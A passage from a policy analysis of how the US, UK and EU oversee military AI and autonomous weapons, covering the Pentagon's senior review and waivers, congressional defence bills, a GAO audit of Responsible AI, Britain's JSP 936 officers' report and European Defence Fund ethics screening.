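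On this reading, a soldier exercises judgment over the drone if he studies the area, checks for nearby civilians, sets the time limit and launches it, even though he may never see the vehicle it destroys.

American diplomats explained their preference for "judgment" over "control" in a 2018 paper for the United Nations talks on autonomous weapons. They argued that an operator might control every function of a weapon yet exercise very little judgment, approving each strike by reflex because a computer recommended it. They also argued that automation can help a weapon do what its commander intends, as when a missile homes in on its target. A strict control test could also have ruled out weapons that the United States has used for decades, such as Phalanx, which has to fire faster than a person can approve each shot. The European Defence Fund nevertheless uses a test of "meaningful human control".

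The American argument is a good reason not to treat a button press as a safeguard, but it does not settle how much judgment is enough. The directive does not specify how much the soldier has to know about the area, how old his information may be, or whether one decision can cover 100 drones. Arms Control Today notes that the phrase "has lacked a clear definition". The requirement that a weapon stay within the time and area its commander intended limits the problem somewhat, but the commander can choose a long time and a large area.

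### Waivers

In cases of "urgent military need", any of the four officials who take part in the reviews can ask the deputy defence secretary to waive them. The directive does not define urgent need, and it sets no end date for waivers.

A waiver removes the two approvals and the checks in the table, but the directive's other rules still apply, including those on testing, legal review and human judgment in the design. At the start of a war, the Army could therefore give the drone to its troops without senior officials approving it or checking whether the Army had followed those rules.

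Section 1061 of the defence act for fiscal 2026 requires the Pentagon to notify Congress's defence committees of each waiver within 30 days. The notice must be unclassified, though it can have a classified annex. It must describe the weapon, give the reason for the waiver and estimate how long the waiver will last. Basumallik and colleagues point out that the committees might not hear if a waiver outlasts the estimate, and suggest that Congress require an update.

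The Barrier Removal Board could be another way around the review, though the duty to notify Congress would presumably apply to its waivers of the directive as well.

### What the public record shows

No official count of reviews, approvals, refusals or waivers appears to be public. In 2019, seven years after the first directive, the Congressional Research Service reported that "no weapon system is known to have gone through" senior review (cited in Human Rights Watch, 2023). On 30 January 2023, a Pentagon official briefed civil society groups on the new version of the directive. Asked whether any weapon had been through the process yet, he replied that he could not comment on individual systems.

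Congress has since required the Pentagon to give its defence committees more information:

- a briefing within 30 days of any change to the directive (fiscal 2024 act);
- annual reports until the end of 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons, including any that received a waiver (fiscal 2025 act);
- a notice of each waiver (fiscal 2026 act).

The committees may therefore know much more than the public. But none of these duties, as Basumallik and colleagues describe them, clearly covers refusals, or decisions that a weapon is exempt.

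Without figures, nobody outside the Pentagon and the committees can show that the review has stopped a dangerous weapon, or that it approves everything. There are several possible reasons why no reviews were known to have taken place by 2019. The armed forces may not have wanted any weapon that needed approval, or officials may have reviewed some in secret. Engineers may also have had a person select every target so that their weapon would be exempt, in which case the directive changed designs without any reviews. More worryingly, someone may have misclassified a weapon that should have been reviewed.

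Even a published refusal rate would be hard to interpret, because programme managers who expect a refusal may never apply. A list of exemption decisions, with reasons, would be more informative, since those decisions determine which autonomous weapons senior officials do not review.

### Too weak, or mistaken for a ban

Human Rights Watch called the 2023 directive an inadequate response to the ethical, legal and security risks of autonomous weapons. It also asked who decides whether a weapon needs a review. The complaint about vagueness is partly right. The central phrase has no measurable content, and the directive requires two officials to develop "concrete, testable requirements" for applying the AI Ethical Principles, which would be unnecessary if the principles were already testable. But the exemptions and the list of officials who must give approval are fairly precise. The directive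 clearly allows waivers, but the public record does not show how often, if ever, the Pentagon has used one.

Breaking Defense's *DoD's clarified AI policy flashes 'green light' for robotic weapons* (2023) reported that the Pentagon's revised directive on autonomous weapons still did not forbid anyone to develop or deploy them. People who want the Pentagon to move faster complain that developers mistake the directive for a ban, or are so unsure about it that they avoid useful work.

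There is some evidence that the old process confused people. The revision lengthened the directive from 15 pages to 24 and added the flow chart and the working group. Experts told Breaking Defense that these additions made the policy more helpful without imposing major new limits. According to Paul Scharre, who led the group that drafted the original directive, the revision was the first major update since 2012 (*DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy*, 2023), so any confusion could have spread for more than a decade. But to show that the confusion harmed the armed forces, someone would have to identify projects that developers dropped because of the directive, and no such list appears to be public.

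Any discouraging effect the directive once had on investment is no longer visible in the Pentagon's plans. Its 2027 budget request included about $54 billion for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, according to Inside Government Contracts' *The Pentagon's New Sub-Unified Command for Autonomous Warfare* (2026). That is more than 200 times the roughly $226 million the group had previously received. The request does not show how many of the weapons would need senior review, because drones whose operators pick each target are exempt.

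Both complaints can be true. A vague standard can lead a cautious programme manager to give up on a weapon that the officials would have approved, and a bolder manager to decide that his weapon is exempt and continue developing it.

### The order to rewrite the directive

NSPM-11 gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September 2026, to update the directive. No new version appears to have become public by early December, although the Pentagon should have briefed the defence committees if it changed the text.

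The memorandum orders yearly reviews, which are meant to keep up with AI and to ensure the adoption of systems that "respect the chain of command and operational authorities". This phrase could be meant to rule out a machine that disobeys orders, but it could equally be meant to rule out a supplier that limits what its AI will do for a commander.

In *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, Klare (2026) considers the memorandum more cautious than the administration's earlier policy because it requires rigorous testing. Under the memorandum, agencies must also remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". Officials rewriting the directive could use the testing requirement to justify keeping the senior review and the instruction on barriers to justify shortening it.

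They also have to decide what the directive covers. The lack of agreement on what "autonomous weapons" means is a critical gap, according to Tan. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* reports that the House Armed Services Committee wanted the directive to cover mission planning as well. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, told the magazine that this would be a "big change". In the Army example, the rules would then apply to the software that told the soldier where to send the drone, even if the drone itself was exempt.

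### The Autonomous Warfare Command

Hegseth announced the Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September 2026. It would be the 12th combatant command, according to Peniston's *Hegseth plans 'Autonomous Warfare Command'* (2026). Combatant commands direct forces from all the services in one region or for one purpose. Southern Command, which covers Central and South America and the Caribbean, had already set up its own, smaller body with almost the same name in April (U.S. Southern Command, *SOUTHCOM establishes Autonomous Warfare Command*, 2026).

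The new command needs authorisation from Congress. According to a memo of 30 November that Vincent obtained, the Pentagon wants to choose a commander by 7 January 2027 and have the command working at a basic level by 1 October 2027. The project's leaders want the command to have "service-like authorities", which would let it do some of the work that the Army, Navy and Air Force do for themselves. They plan to discuss powers over acquisition with Congress by the end of December. If no law follows, the defence secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary", according to their memo.

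Those powers matter for the senior review because the directive assigns different duties to different parts of the department. The military departments, the defence agencies and Special Operations Command, which buys some of its own equipment, must submit their weapons for approval. Other combatant commanders must use weapons as approved, and need permission to use or modify an exempt weapon in a way that the exemption does not cover. If the Autonomous Warfare Command started to develop its own weapons, they would still need approval, since that rule applies across the department, but the directive does not yet require the head of that command to request it.

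The Senate Armed Services Committee has proposed a separate command for robotics and autonomous systems. Its commander would be the main authority for their operational tests and could buy limited numbers of prototypes, according to a summary by PolicyRisk, a website that tracks legislation. The same person would therefore be responsible for getting drones into service quickly and for overseeing tests that might delay them.

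### Writing the review into law

The House and Senate both addressed autonomous weapons in their versions of the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) for fiscal 2027, the annual defence policy bill. *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026) describes the two versions as part of a wider effort by lawmakers to check the Pentagon's power over policy.

The House text leaves most decisions to the Pentagon. It would give the department a year to update its policy and would require procedures to identify the people responsible for authorising, supervising and ending each use of force.

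The text that the Senate committee approved on 10 June would write the existing review process into law. Arms Control Today reports that it largely follows a bill by the Democratic senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed, and that the Republican majority accepted it into the draft. Another Democrat, Mark Kelly, added the principle of "ultimate human responsibility" for the use of force. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026) describe this principle in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'* as a way to keep humans in authority over lethal force. The draft also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology.

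The committee kept the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" but added requirements for the weapon itself. Operators must be able to supervise it, intervene and end an attack. It must have a fail-safe that allows manual control, and it must record the data and logic it used to select targets. The Army's drone might have difficulty meeting these requirements if it flew beyond radio range or an enemy jammed its signal. The current directive requires clear procedures for switching functions off, which is easier to satisfy. According to PolicyRisk's summary, some rules would also apply before prototyping, earlier than the current review.

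The Senate text would also create a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses, which could supply some of the evidence now missing. Much of the checking would fall to the Pentagon's operational test office, whose budget the administration had proposed to cut by two-thirds.

If the Senate rules became law, a new defence secretary could not cancel the review and the Barrier Removal Board could not waive it. The effect on the existing waiver is less certain because, according to Basumallik and colleagues, the Senate text does not address it directly. Wilbanks and Chappell (2026), in *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI*, argue that the Senate proposals leave important gaps in civilian protection. In October, the Center for American Progress's *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* called for "robust guardrails" in the final act.

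The House committee reported its bill, *H. R. 8800* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), on 15 June. By mid-October the full House had passed its version, but only a committee had approved the Senate's, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026). A new text, the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), followed on 8 December. It refers to a joint explanatory statement, which usually accompanies a compromise between the two chambers.

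The new bill's titles on procurement and research include sections on the autonomy of unmanned ships and on weapons against small drones, but none on the senior review. Negotiators may have kept the Senate rules in a later title, which is where Congress put the waiver notice in the previous year's act. Until a bill becomes law, the Pentagon can rewrite or cancel the review on its own authority, as long as it briefs the defence committees within 30 days.

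## Audits of compliance

The results of the Pentagon's senior reviews are secret, but GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress, published an audit of the department's wider promises about AI on 14 October 2026. It covered "Responsible AI", the department's name for putting its five ethics principles into practice through the 2021 tenets and the 2022 Pathway. Most of the findings concern procedures, meetings and staff, so they bear more directly on enforcement than on the policies' effects.

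### How GAO examined the department

The Senate requested the GAO audit in a report accompanying its defence bill for fiscal 2025. The audit ran from September 2024 to October 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026). The auditors interviewed officials, read the department's records and surveyed ten of its components: the Army, Navy, Air Force, Space Force, Marine Corps, Special Operations Command, Cyber Command and three agencies that deal with intelligence, mapping and weapons of mass destruction.

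Each component answered questions about a single AI project. The ten projects included automatic target recognition and "agentic" AI (software that carries out a series of steps on its own). The survey ran from 12 June to 14 August 2025, and GAO updated its project summaries until March 2026.

GAO warned against generalising from its ten projects to the 378 that the department had reported. If the ten had been a random sample and four had some fault, the share of all projects with that fault could plausibly be between 12% and 74%, or about 46 to 279 projects. GAO's sample was one project from each of ten selected components, so this range does not strictly apply. Officials also told GAO that the real number of projects was probably higher than 378.

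The components answered the survey in the summer of 2025, before the January 2026 strategy made speed the department's first priority. The survey therefore describes the department under the older policy and can't show whether the new one improved or worsened compliance.

### What the ten components reported

EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* gives the main results.

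| Subject | Answers |
|---|---|
| Requirements that match the Responsible AI tenets | Four respondents said their project had none |
| Continuous monitoring of the system's outputs after deployment | Seven said it would happen; three did not know |
| Operational risks | Six said their office had identified some; four said it had not |
| Oversight bodies | Nine components had established them in guidance, or begun to |
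| Oversight activities, such as regular checks | Seven had taken steps to set them up in guidance |

The first row is the most troubling because testers check a system against its requirements and may never test for a principle that the requirements omit. The tenet on requirements was meant to prevent this, but it apparently had no effect on four of the ten projects.

There are milder explanations. An early-stage project may not have formal requirements yet. Requirements can also cover accuracy or security without using the tenets' wording, and two officials could disagree about whether such requirements "match" the tenets.

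The four respondents did not necessarily admit to breaking a rule. The tenets come from a deputy secretary's memorandum. The department has not turned them into a DOD instruction, which it uses for lasting internal rules such as those on human subjects. A project office could also have decided that the tenet on requirements did not apply to its project.

The three "don't know" answers on monitoring matter for the "governable" principle, because nobody can stop a system for misbehaving without noticing the misbehaviour. An official who gave that answer may work on another part of the project, or may have asked and found that nobody had decided whether to monitor the system's outputs. The seven positive answers are statements of intent about monitoring after deployment, and GAO's figures do not show how many of those arrangements exist.

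It is hard to say which answer about operational risks is better. An office that searches carefully will usually find some risks, so the six that reported them may be the more careful offices. The other four may have simple projects or may not have looked.

The high scores for oversight bodies need similar caution, because a component can establish a board "in guidance" by writing a document that describes it, even if the board has never met or sent a project back for more work. EconoTimes reports that all ten components had taken at least one step to apply the governance tenet to their project, which is a low bar.

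Two respondents described specific obstacles in their written answers, which makes those answers more informative than the counts. A Marine Corps respondent reported that the Responsible AI tools were not available on classified systems, where much of the most sensitive military work is done. An Air Force respondent reported that the data, algorithms and characteristics of suppliers' proprietary models were not transparent.

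The Air Force problem is relevant to the "traceable" principle. An auditor can't trace a commercial model's methods and data sources if the supplier keeps them secret. The department would have to require this information in the contract, but in 2020 officials chose not to make the principles binding on suppliers.

### An unfinished plan

The Office of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer, which replaced the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center in 2022, is responsible for carrying out the Pathway. In April 2026, almost four years after the Pathway was published, the office's records showed that 29 of its 64 lines of effort were incomplete.

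Bureaucracy Times' *Pentagon Pushes Battlefield AI While Oversight Plan Falls Behind Its Own Targets* (2026) compares the department's progress with its own targets, which were to finish 56% of the lines by the end of fiscal 2024, 76% by the end of fiscal 2025 and 84% by the end of fiscal 2026. The 35 finished lines come to 54.7%, so the department was still one line short of its first target about 18 months after the deadline. To meet the third target, it would have had to finish another 19 lines between April and September 2026, but it had averaged about nine a year since 2022.

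Even a completed plan would be weak evidence of responsible AI, because the lines vary widely in difficulty. Officials told GAO that one of the first lines they finished called for components to designate or hire people to lead the work, which a component could do by adding a title to an existing job. Another line might take years of research into testing methods, but each counts as one. If offices finished the easy lines first, as most people would, the 55% overstates how much work they have done.

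GAO found that the AI office tracked finished tasks but had not developed metrics for the implementation of Responsible AI itself. An official could report that 35 tasks were complete without knowing whether any project had become safer or easier to stop. By contrast, the January 2026 strategy required the department to measure how new AI affects its missions.

### The council and the office

The May 2021 memorandum created a working council to connect the components. Officials in the AI office said the council did not meet between late 2024 and August 2025 because of competing work, including a set of tools for generative AI and a government-wide project on managing AI risks.

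Officials from four components told GAO that they had run into problems during those months that "would have benefited from collaboration". Joint Staff officials had trouble coordinating their share of the Pathway. Air Force officials were building their own oversight system and struggled to find out how other components had done it. These problems wasted time and duplicated effort, but Bot Mutiny's account of the audit does not mention any unsafe system that the council would have caught.

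GAO conducted almost all of its survey during this gap, so some of the uncertainty in the answers may reflect poor coordination that year, and a survey in 2024 might have produced better results. The council has met again since August 2025, but it has no charter to define its members' roles or how often they meet. GAO judged that the council "is at risk of lapsing again".

The AI office's Responsible AI Division is understaffed. In 2023 the department authorised ten posts for it, including an AI ethicist. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that the division had filled only three by February 2026. Officials told GAO that the division was unlikely to fill the other seven while the AI office was restructuring. GAO did not identify the vacant posts, so it is unclear whether the division has its ethicist.

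The Pathway has the central office write guidance and the components carry it out, so the office's three people do not have to check all 378 reported projects themselves. The vacancies probably do the most harm to the central work, which includes the tools that the Marine Corps respondent could not use on classified systems.

Even with a full staff, the division would not be an inspectorate. Officials told GAO that its task is to speed up the adoption of AI by building trust through testing and monitoring, while also "streamlining policy/regulatory barriers". Testing can speed up adoption, since commanders are more likely to use software they trust. But when a test result gives reason to delay, the division's staff have to choose between their job of testing and their job of speeding up adoption.

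The AI office also moved down the hierarchy in August 2025. Its head had reported directly to the deputy defence secretary and now reports to the undersecretary for research and engineering. The change may help the office influence projects early, when design changes are cheap. It also means that a complaint about a research project would normally go first to the official in charge of military research.

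### Recommendations without a penalty

GAO recommended that the defence secretary have the AI office issue a charter for the council and address the division's staffing needs. The department agreed to both recommendations by email. On 24 October, ten days after publication, EconoTimes reported that GAO still listed both as open and had set no completion date.

The department's agreement does not commit it to much. GAO can demand documents, publish its findings and keep a public list of unfinished recommendations, but it can't order an agency to act or fine it for refusing. By law the department must tell Congress within 180 days what it has done, here by mid-April 2027. In the earlier calculation of when compliance is worthwhile, GAO raises the chance that somebody finds a failure, but the chance that somebody then acts on it depends on Congress.

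GAO seems to have reached the same conclusion. It also suggested that Congress consider ordering the department to carry out recommendations from two earlier audits, on collaboration and the AI workforce. The department agreed to those recommendations long ago but still has not completed them.

| Audit | What GAO recommended | Status |
|---|---|---|
| March 2022 | Define the roles of the services and other organisations that work together on AI | Open; DOD expects to finish by April 2027 |
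| December 2023 | Make someone responsible for identifying the department's AI workforce | Open; DOD expected to finish by the end of March 2027 |
| December 2023 | Set a timeline for identifying that workforce | Open; DOD planned to label the relevant jobs by September 2026, and said it needed more money |
| December 2023 | Make the workforce plans consistent with one another | Partly done |

In September 2024, Defense Department officials told GAO that the department would issue a charter for its AI office the following month and a directive on everyone's roles soon after. It issued the charter in November, but had not issued the directive by August 2025, when it moved the AI office and ordered a rewrite of the charter. In August 2026 officials were still coordinating both documents. If they meet their current estimate, settling everyone's roles will have taken five years.

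The workforce recommendations matter for the seven vacant posts because managers who don't know where the department's AI specialists are will find it hard to move one into an empty post. GAO's 2023 audit found that the department could not fully identify who belonged to its AI workforce or which jobs needed AI skills. Civilian agencies have a related problem. In GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), officials from several parts of the government reported difficulty getting technical experts to evaluate contractors' proposals.

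The Pentagon is normally slow to comply with GAO recommendations, not only those on AI ethics. It had 1,567 open GAO recommendations of every kind in the summer of 2026, according to Legis1, a news service that covers Congress. GAO had marked 53 of them as priorities. Of the 79 priority recommendations a year earlier, the department carried out 17, or about a fifth. The open recommendations on AI are therefore weak evidence that the department is particularly hostile to the ethics principles, and better evidence that an audit alone seldom forces quick change.

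A closed recommendation does not always prove that practice has changed. In its 2022 audit, GAO recommended that the department issue guidance that defined outcomes for AI work and included performance indicators. GAO closed the recommendation because a 2023 strategy listed outcomes and guidance from 2024 described how to develop and assess indicators. The department had done what GAO asked, but in 2026 the AI office still had no metrics for implementing Responsible AI.

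The department could also follow the two new recommendations without giving anyone the power to reject a system, even if a charter required the council to meet every three months and the department filled all ten posts. Neither recommendation asks the department to test individual projects against the principles or to publish the results.

### The missing evidence about weapons

GAO's figures do not show whether the ethics policies changed, delayed or cancelled any weapon. To find out, auditors would have to follow individual projects from their requirements to the decision to field them.

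If testers discovered that a recognition program confused ambulances with lorries at dusk, auditors would need records showing which requirement the program failed, which official decided what to do, and whether engineers fixed the fault before troops received the software. They would also have to ask whether the ethics principles made any difference. The Army already has a reason to avoid wasting missiles on ambulances, so it might have demanded the same repair without any written principles. The clearest evidence that the principles had an effect would be a change that raised costs or reduced performance and that officials made only because a principle required it.

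GAO's survey results do not show whether the policies had an effect, because the survey recorded projects' written requirements rather than changes to their software. An engineer might have added an off switch after a training course on the principles, but if her project's requirements never mentioned one, the survey would record no matching requirement. The survey could also give the highest rating to a project whose managers had copied the tenets into every document without changing the software.

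The best-supported findings are about how compliance was administered. The count of unfinished lines comes from the AI office's own records. Its officials also admitted to the missed meetings and empty posts, which they had little reason to invent. The survey answers are weaker evidence because they rest on what one respondent knew about one project.

### The British officers' own report

In October 2025, Britain's Ministry of Defence published a report by its Responsible AI Senior Officers on their own first year of work under JSP 936, the ministry's rulebook on dependable AI. Seventeen organisations have one such officer each, from the Army and Royal Navy to the Oil and Pipeline Agency and Sheffield Forgemasters, a state-owned steelmaker. Each officer submits an annual statement on how well the organisation governs its AI, and the report summarises these statements.

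The report contains almost no numbers. Over half of the organisations had introduced guidance and training on AI ethics. "Most" had a strong understanding of where they used AI, "several" had put the new rules into their existing procedures, and a minority were not yet using AI. The report does not give the number of AI systems in use or the numbers that officials had assessed, rejected or sent back. Under the ministry's policy, AI that is new, contentious or especially risky may need approval at a very senior level, sometimes from a minister. The report does not include how often anyone sought that approval.

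The officers' job partly explains this. According to the UK Ministry of Defence, they make sure that their organisation has suitable procedures and that staff can escalate serious concerns. The ministry says they are not responsible for assuring individual systems and do not test or certify them. Like GAO's survey, their report therefore describes how organisations manage AI but does not establish what happened to any particular weapon.

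The two documents are most directly comparable on staffing, and both describe a shortage. GAO reported that three of ten posts were filled. The British officers wrote that a shortage of qualified and experienced people was the most significant challenge in all of their statements, but they did not say how many people they had or needed. Readers can therefore track only the American shortage over time.

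The officers admitted several weaknesses, and these admissions are credible because they are unflattering to the officers themselves. They called the ministry's work on responsible AI "formative" and reported that the work of turning general policy into practical guidance for particular uses was unfinished. They wanted more consistent contract terms, and warned that organisations without enough expertise could duplicate each other's work and frustrate suppliers.

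The favourable judgments deserve less weight. The officers concluded that the level of governance in each organisation matched its level of AI activity, and that local management of ethical risks was "appropriate" to those risks, but they published no evidence that would let an outsider test either claim. A poor verdict on an organisation would also have reflected partly on the officer who gave it.

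GAO relied on self-reporting too, since its ten respondents described their own projects. But GAO wrote the questions, could compare some of the answers with documents, and published the results without needing the department's approval. It also keeps its recommendations open until it sees evidence of action. The British report ends with a promise to carry out "the report's recommendations" over the following months, but the published text never lists them, so outsiders can't easily check whether the ministry kept the promise.

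Parliament has examined military AI but has not audited compliance with JSP 936. A House of Lords committee published a report on AI in weapon systems in December 2023, almost a year before JSP 936 appeared. The House of Commons Defence Committee reported on the ministry's AI expertise in January 2025, about two months after JSP 936 appeared and before the officers had completed their first statements. The National Audit Office, which audits government spending for Parliament, does not appear to have published an examination of how well the ministry follows JSP 936. Such an examination could draw on the auditable evidence that JSP 936 requires for every statement the officers make.

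## Funding records from the European Defence Fund

Regulation 2021/697, the law governing the European Defence Fund (EDF), makes ethics a condition of receiving research money. The European Commission, the EU's executive, runs the fund and must reject any proposal it considers ethically unacceptable. Only the European Parliament and the member governments, acting together, can change that requirement, whereas a minister can withdraw the American and British policies on military AI, which are internal documents.

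All 27 governments voted for the regulation in 2021. Turek (2024), in *The European Defence Fund*, calls it the first legally binding act at international level to deal explicitly with autonomy in weapons. But it restricts only what the EU's fund pays for, so a member state can still develop any lawful weapon with national money.

The fund spends about €1.14 billion a year, equal to roughly 11% of all defence research and development spending in the EU, according to the European Commission's *Interim Evaluation of the European Defence Fund* (2025). Its rules probably matter most in smaller countries. In the fund's first year, companies and laboratories in 15 member states received about as much from it as their governments spent on defence research and development, or more.

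### What the fund will not pay for

Article 10(6) of the regulation, reproduced in EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2018)476* (2021), bars the fund from supporting any product that international law prohibits. It also bars funding for work on lethal autonomous weapons that strike humans "without the possibility for meaningful human control" over the choice of target and the decision to attack.

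Article 2 defines 24 terms, but not "lethal autonomous weapon" or "meaningful human control". It defines "control" only as decisive influence over a company or other legal entity.

According to Turek, the Commission's first draft mentioned weapons without human control only in its preamble. Parliament then proposed to exclude weapons "without meaningful human control" over selecting and attacking individual targets, so a weapon would have needed actual human control to qualify for funding. The final wording requires only that control be possible, and the exclusion covers only strikes against humans.

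The fund could therefore probably pay for a drone like the Army's in the earlier example, which hunts for radar vehicles by itself. The attack might kill the vehicle's crew, but a strike "against humans" most naturally means one that targets people. The Pentagon's directive is stricter about such a drone, because senior officials have to approve it. But those officials may also approve a weapon that picks out people by itself, and there the European rule is stricter, because the fund can't pay for such a weapon unless people could exercise meaningful control over it.

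Article 10(6) also lets the fund support early-warning systems and "countermeasures for defensive purposes". This exception matters for defences against crewed targets, such as aircraft or fast boats. A system that shoots down missiles would not need it, because it does not strike humans. The regulation does not define "defensive purposes", and applicants could describe many weapons that way.

It is harder to tell whether the exclusion covers recognition software. A program that finds people in drone video is not itself a weapon, so a project that develops only the program may fall outside the exclusion, even if an army later connects the program to a weapon. Such software can reach a battlefield quickly. Ukraine's armed forces already use threat-recognition software from AI4DEF, a project under one of the fund's predecessors, according to the European Commission's *The European Defence Fund*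 (2025).

### From application to grant

A project has to pass through several checks:

1. The applicants complete an ethics self-assessment.
2. Evaluators rank the proposals, and the Commission's project officers look for ethical issues that the applicants have not declared.
3. Proposals on the funding list or the reserve list go to ethics screening if the applicants or the project officers have flagged an issue. With help from outside experts, the Commission clears the proposal, clears it with conditions, or withholds clearance.
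4. A proposal without clearance goes to a fuller ethics assessment, and the Commission must reject it if it is not ethically acceptable.
5. The Commission writes any conditions into the grant agreement.
6. Participants obtain the approvals they need from bodies such as local ethics committees before the relevant work starts. Project officers then follow the work through regular reports.

Turek reports that applicants must state in the self-assessment which functions of a weapon will be automated or autonomous, and whether AI could make the weapon indiscriminate. If AI will support human decisions, they must explain how people will "maintain meaningful control over the most important aspects" of the process. Their plans for reducing risk must cover the system's whole life, including after deployment.

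Ethics does not affect how proposals are ranked. The regulation's six general award criteria include innovation, competitiveness and cooperation between countries, but none of them covers better human control. A consortium that spends more on human control than the ethics screening requires gets no extra points for ethics.

If a consortium breaks its ethics conditions, the EU's standard grant agreement lets the Commission reduce the grant, suspend payments, end the agreement or recover money it has already paid. These penalties are substantial threats, since the fund gives an average project about €19 million. The regulation itself requires repayment only when a recipient transfers its results to certain foreign owners contrary to the EU's security interests or the fund's objectives. It does not require repayment from a company that later removes a human control from its product.

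The fund's written rules include all four elements of enforcement, although their central terms are vague. The Commission checks the projects and decides on the penalties, and the regulation also tasks it with making Europe's defence industry more competitive.

### How many proposals the Commission checked

The regulation required the Commission to cover its ethics procedures in the interim evaluation, which it published in June 2025. The figures cover the 2021, 2022 and 2023 calls for proposals.

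| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Proposals submitted | Roughly 500 |
| Ethics screenings | 142 |
| Fuller ethics assessments | 6 |
| Grants with ethics conditions | No published total; at least one |
| Refusals on ethical grounds | No published total |
| Projects funded | 162 |

The first number is an estimate. The Commission received 140 proposals in 2021 and nearly 300 in 2024. The number of proposals rose by 78% in 2023 and 25% in 2024, which implies about 135 in 2022 and 240 in 2023.

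The Commission funded 162 projects but screened only 142 proposals, and some of the screened proposals may have been on the reserve list and never received money. At least 20 funded projects therefore went ahead without an ethics screening, presumably because neither the applicants nor the project officers had flagged an issue. In April 2024 the Commission told Parliament that all EDF proposals "underwent an ethics review", which is accurate only if a self-assessment and a project officer's first look count as a review.

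Only about 4% of the screenings led to a fuller assessment. Most applicants may have proposed work well outside the exclusion, or the experts may have been reluctant to object. The Commission has not published a breakdown by subject, so the figures do not show how many of the six assessments involved AI.

One AI project, EPIIC, is known to have ethics conditions. It received €75 million to develop cockpit systems for fighter aircraft, including AI that works alongside the pilot. Pilots are meant to supervise all the aircraft under their responsibility, crewed or uncrewed. In an answer to a parliamentary question, reprinted in *The European Defence Fund* (Brunet, 2024), the Commission said it had put "recommendations and conditions" into the grant agreement after an ethics assessment, and that it monitors whether the AI complies with the EU's ethics guidelines.

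The answer does not include the conditions, which may have changed how the cockpit presents a target to the pilot or may only have required the consortium to appoint an ethics adviser. EPIIC is therefore weak evidence that the screening changes technology, though it is good evidence that the screening produces obligations.

Özlem Demirel, a left-wing member of the European Parliament, asked in June 2023 whether the Commission had ever found a project unacceptable and modified, suspended or rejected it. The Commission replied almost ten months later that it had not rejected any proposal with conditional clearance, because the applicants had carried out the ethics recommendations or requirements while preparing their grant agreements.

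This suggests that the screening changes some proposals, at least on paper. But Demirel asked about all projects, and the Commission answered only about those with conditional clearance. It may also have rejected proposals that never received clearance, or it may never have rejected any on ethical grounds.

The fund has grown since then. CMS's *AI in Defence in Europe* (2026) counts 62 projects from the 2024 calls and 57 from the 2025 calls. No ethics figures for these projects appear to be public. One of them, Small UAS, is developing an AI-driven swarm of ten uncrewed aircraft with greater autonomy and range. An outsider cannot tell from that description whether the aircraft will carry weapons or whether the grant has ethics conditions.

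### The dispute over self-assessment and industry influence

The European Network Against Arms Trade (ENAAT), which is made up of campaign groups, worked with Brunet's research centre in Barcelona on his report. His first criticism is that the Commission relies too heavily on what applicants report about themselves. He calls the self-assessments "basically a box-ticking exercise" and doubts that outside experts can form an independent view of a project from the applicants' own account.

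The Commission answers that it screens proposals systematically, with help from independent ethics experts. Its project officers can also flag an issue that the applicants left out, so an applicant can't avoid the screening by ticking "no". But the officers and experts work mainly from the applicants' own proposal. If a consortium describes a targeting program as a tool for "situational awareness", the officers and experts may have no other source to check that description against.

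Brunet also reports that the Commission excluded no companies from the 2021 call under the EU's financial rules, and he treats this as a sign that the checks are not serious. This is a weak argument, because a strict check would also exclude nobody if every applicant met the rules.

ENAAT complains of industry influence going back to the fund's origins. In 2015 the Commission set up a group of 16 people whose report led to the fund. Six of them represented arms companies, one represented the industry's lobby group, and two came from institutes that took part in arms research. The five companies that received the most from the 2021 call got more than 30% of the money, and four of them had been represented in the group.

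This is good evidence that industry helped design a fund from which it benefits. It does not show that companies influenced ethics decisions, and large arms makers would probably win a big share of any fund for developing arms. Brunet also overstates their advantage when he writes that member states will have to buy the results. The interim evaluation describes governments' letters of intent as non-binding, and some companies doubted that anyone would buy their products.

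The regulation requires the Commission to seek ethics experts through ministries of defence, other government bodies, universities, research institutes, business associations and defence companies. The experts all need a security clearance. ENAAT and Brunet want civilian ethics committees whose members have no ties to the armed forces or the arms industry.

The European Ombudsman, who investigates the conduct of EU institutions, examined the experts' conflicts of interest. Her *Decision on how the European Commission ensures that there are no conflicts*, signed in December 2024, found that the Commission relied largely on what the experts declared and did not systematically ask about their shareholdings or their families' interests. At the time it replied to her questions, the Commission had never used its power to audit an expert.

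She also found that the system worked when experts disclosed possible conflicts of interest. In the 2021 round, the Commission moved two ethics reviewers to other work because of conflicts. She inspected nine internal notes on possible conflicts among experts of all kinds. In every case the Commission had removed the expert from at least the proposal concerned, but only two of the notes recorded a full assessment. She suggested a detailed declaration of interests and a standard form for assessing conflicts, and closed the inquiry.

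### What secrecy hides

The regulation forbids the Commission to publish the list of experts, though it normally publishes such lists for other EU programmes. The European Ombudsman's *Closing note on the Strategic Initiative on how the European Commission ensures* summarises the Commission's reasons. Publication could expose the experts to outside pressure and reveal who has sensitive knowledge. Some topics also attract so few proposals that a company could work out who had reviewed its application. Member states see the list every year and vet each expert's security credentials, but that vetting is a poor test of independence from the arms industry.

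In its May 2024 request, *Ethics screening and assessments under the European Defence Fund*, ENAAT asked for all documents on the legal and ethical review of 101 funded projects. According to Brunet, the Commission treated this as a request for four general documents, one of which was already public. It refused to release the other three on the grounds that disclosure would seriously undermine its decision-making.

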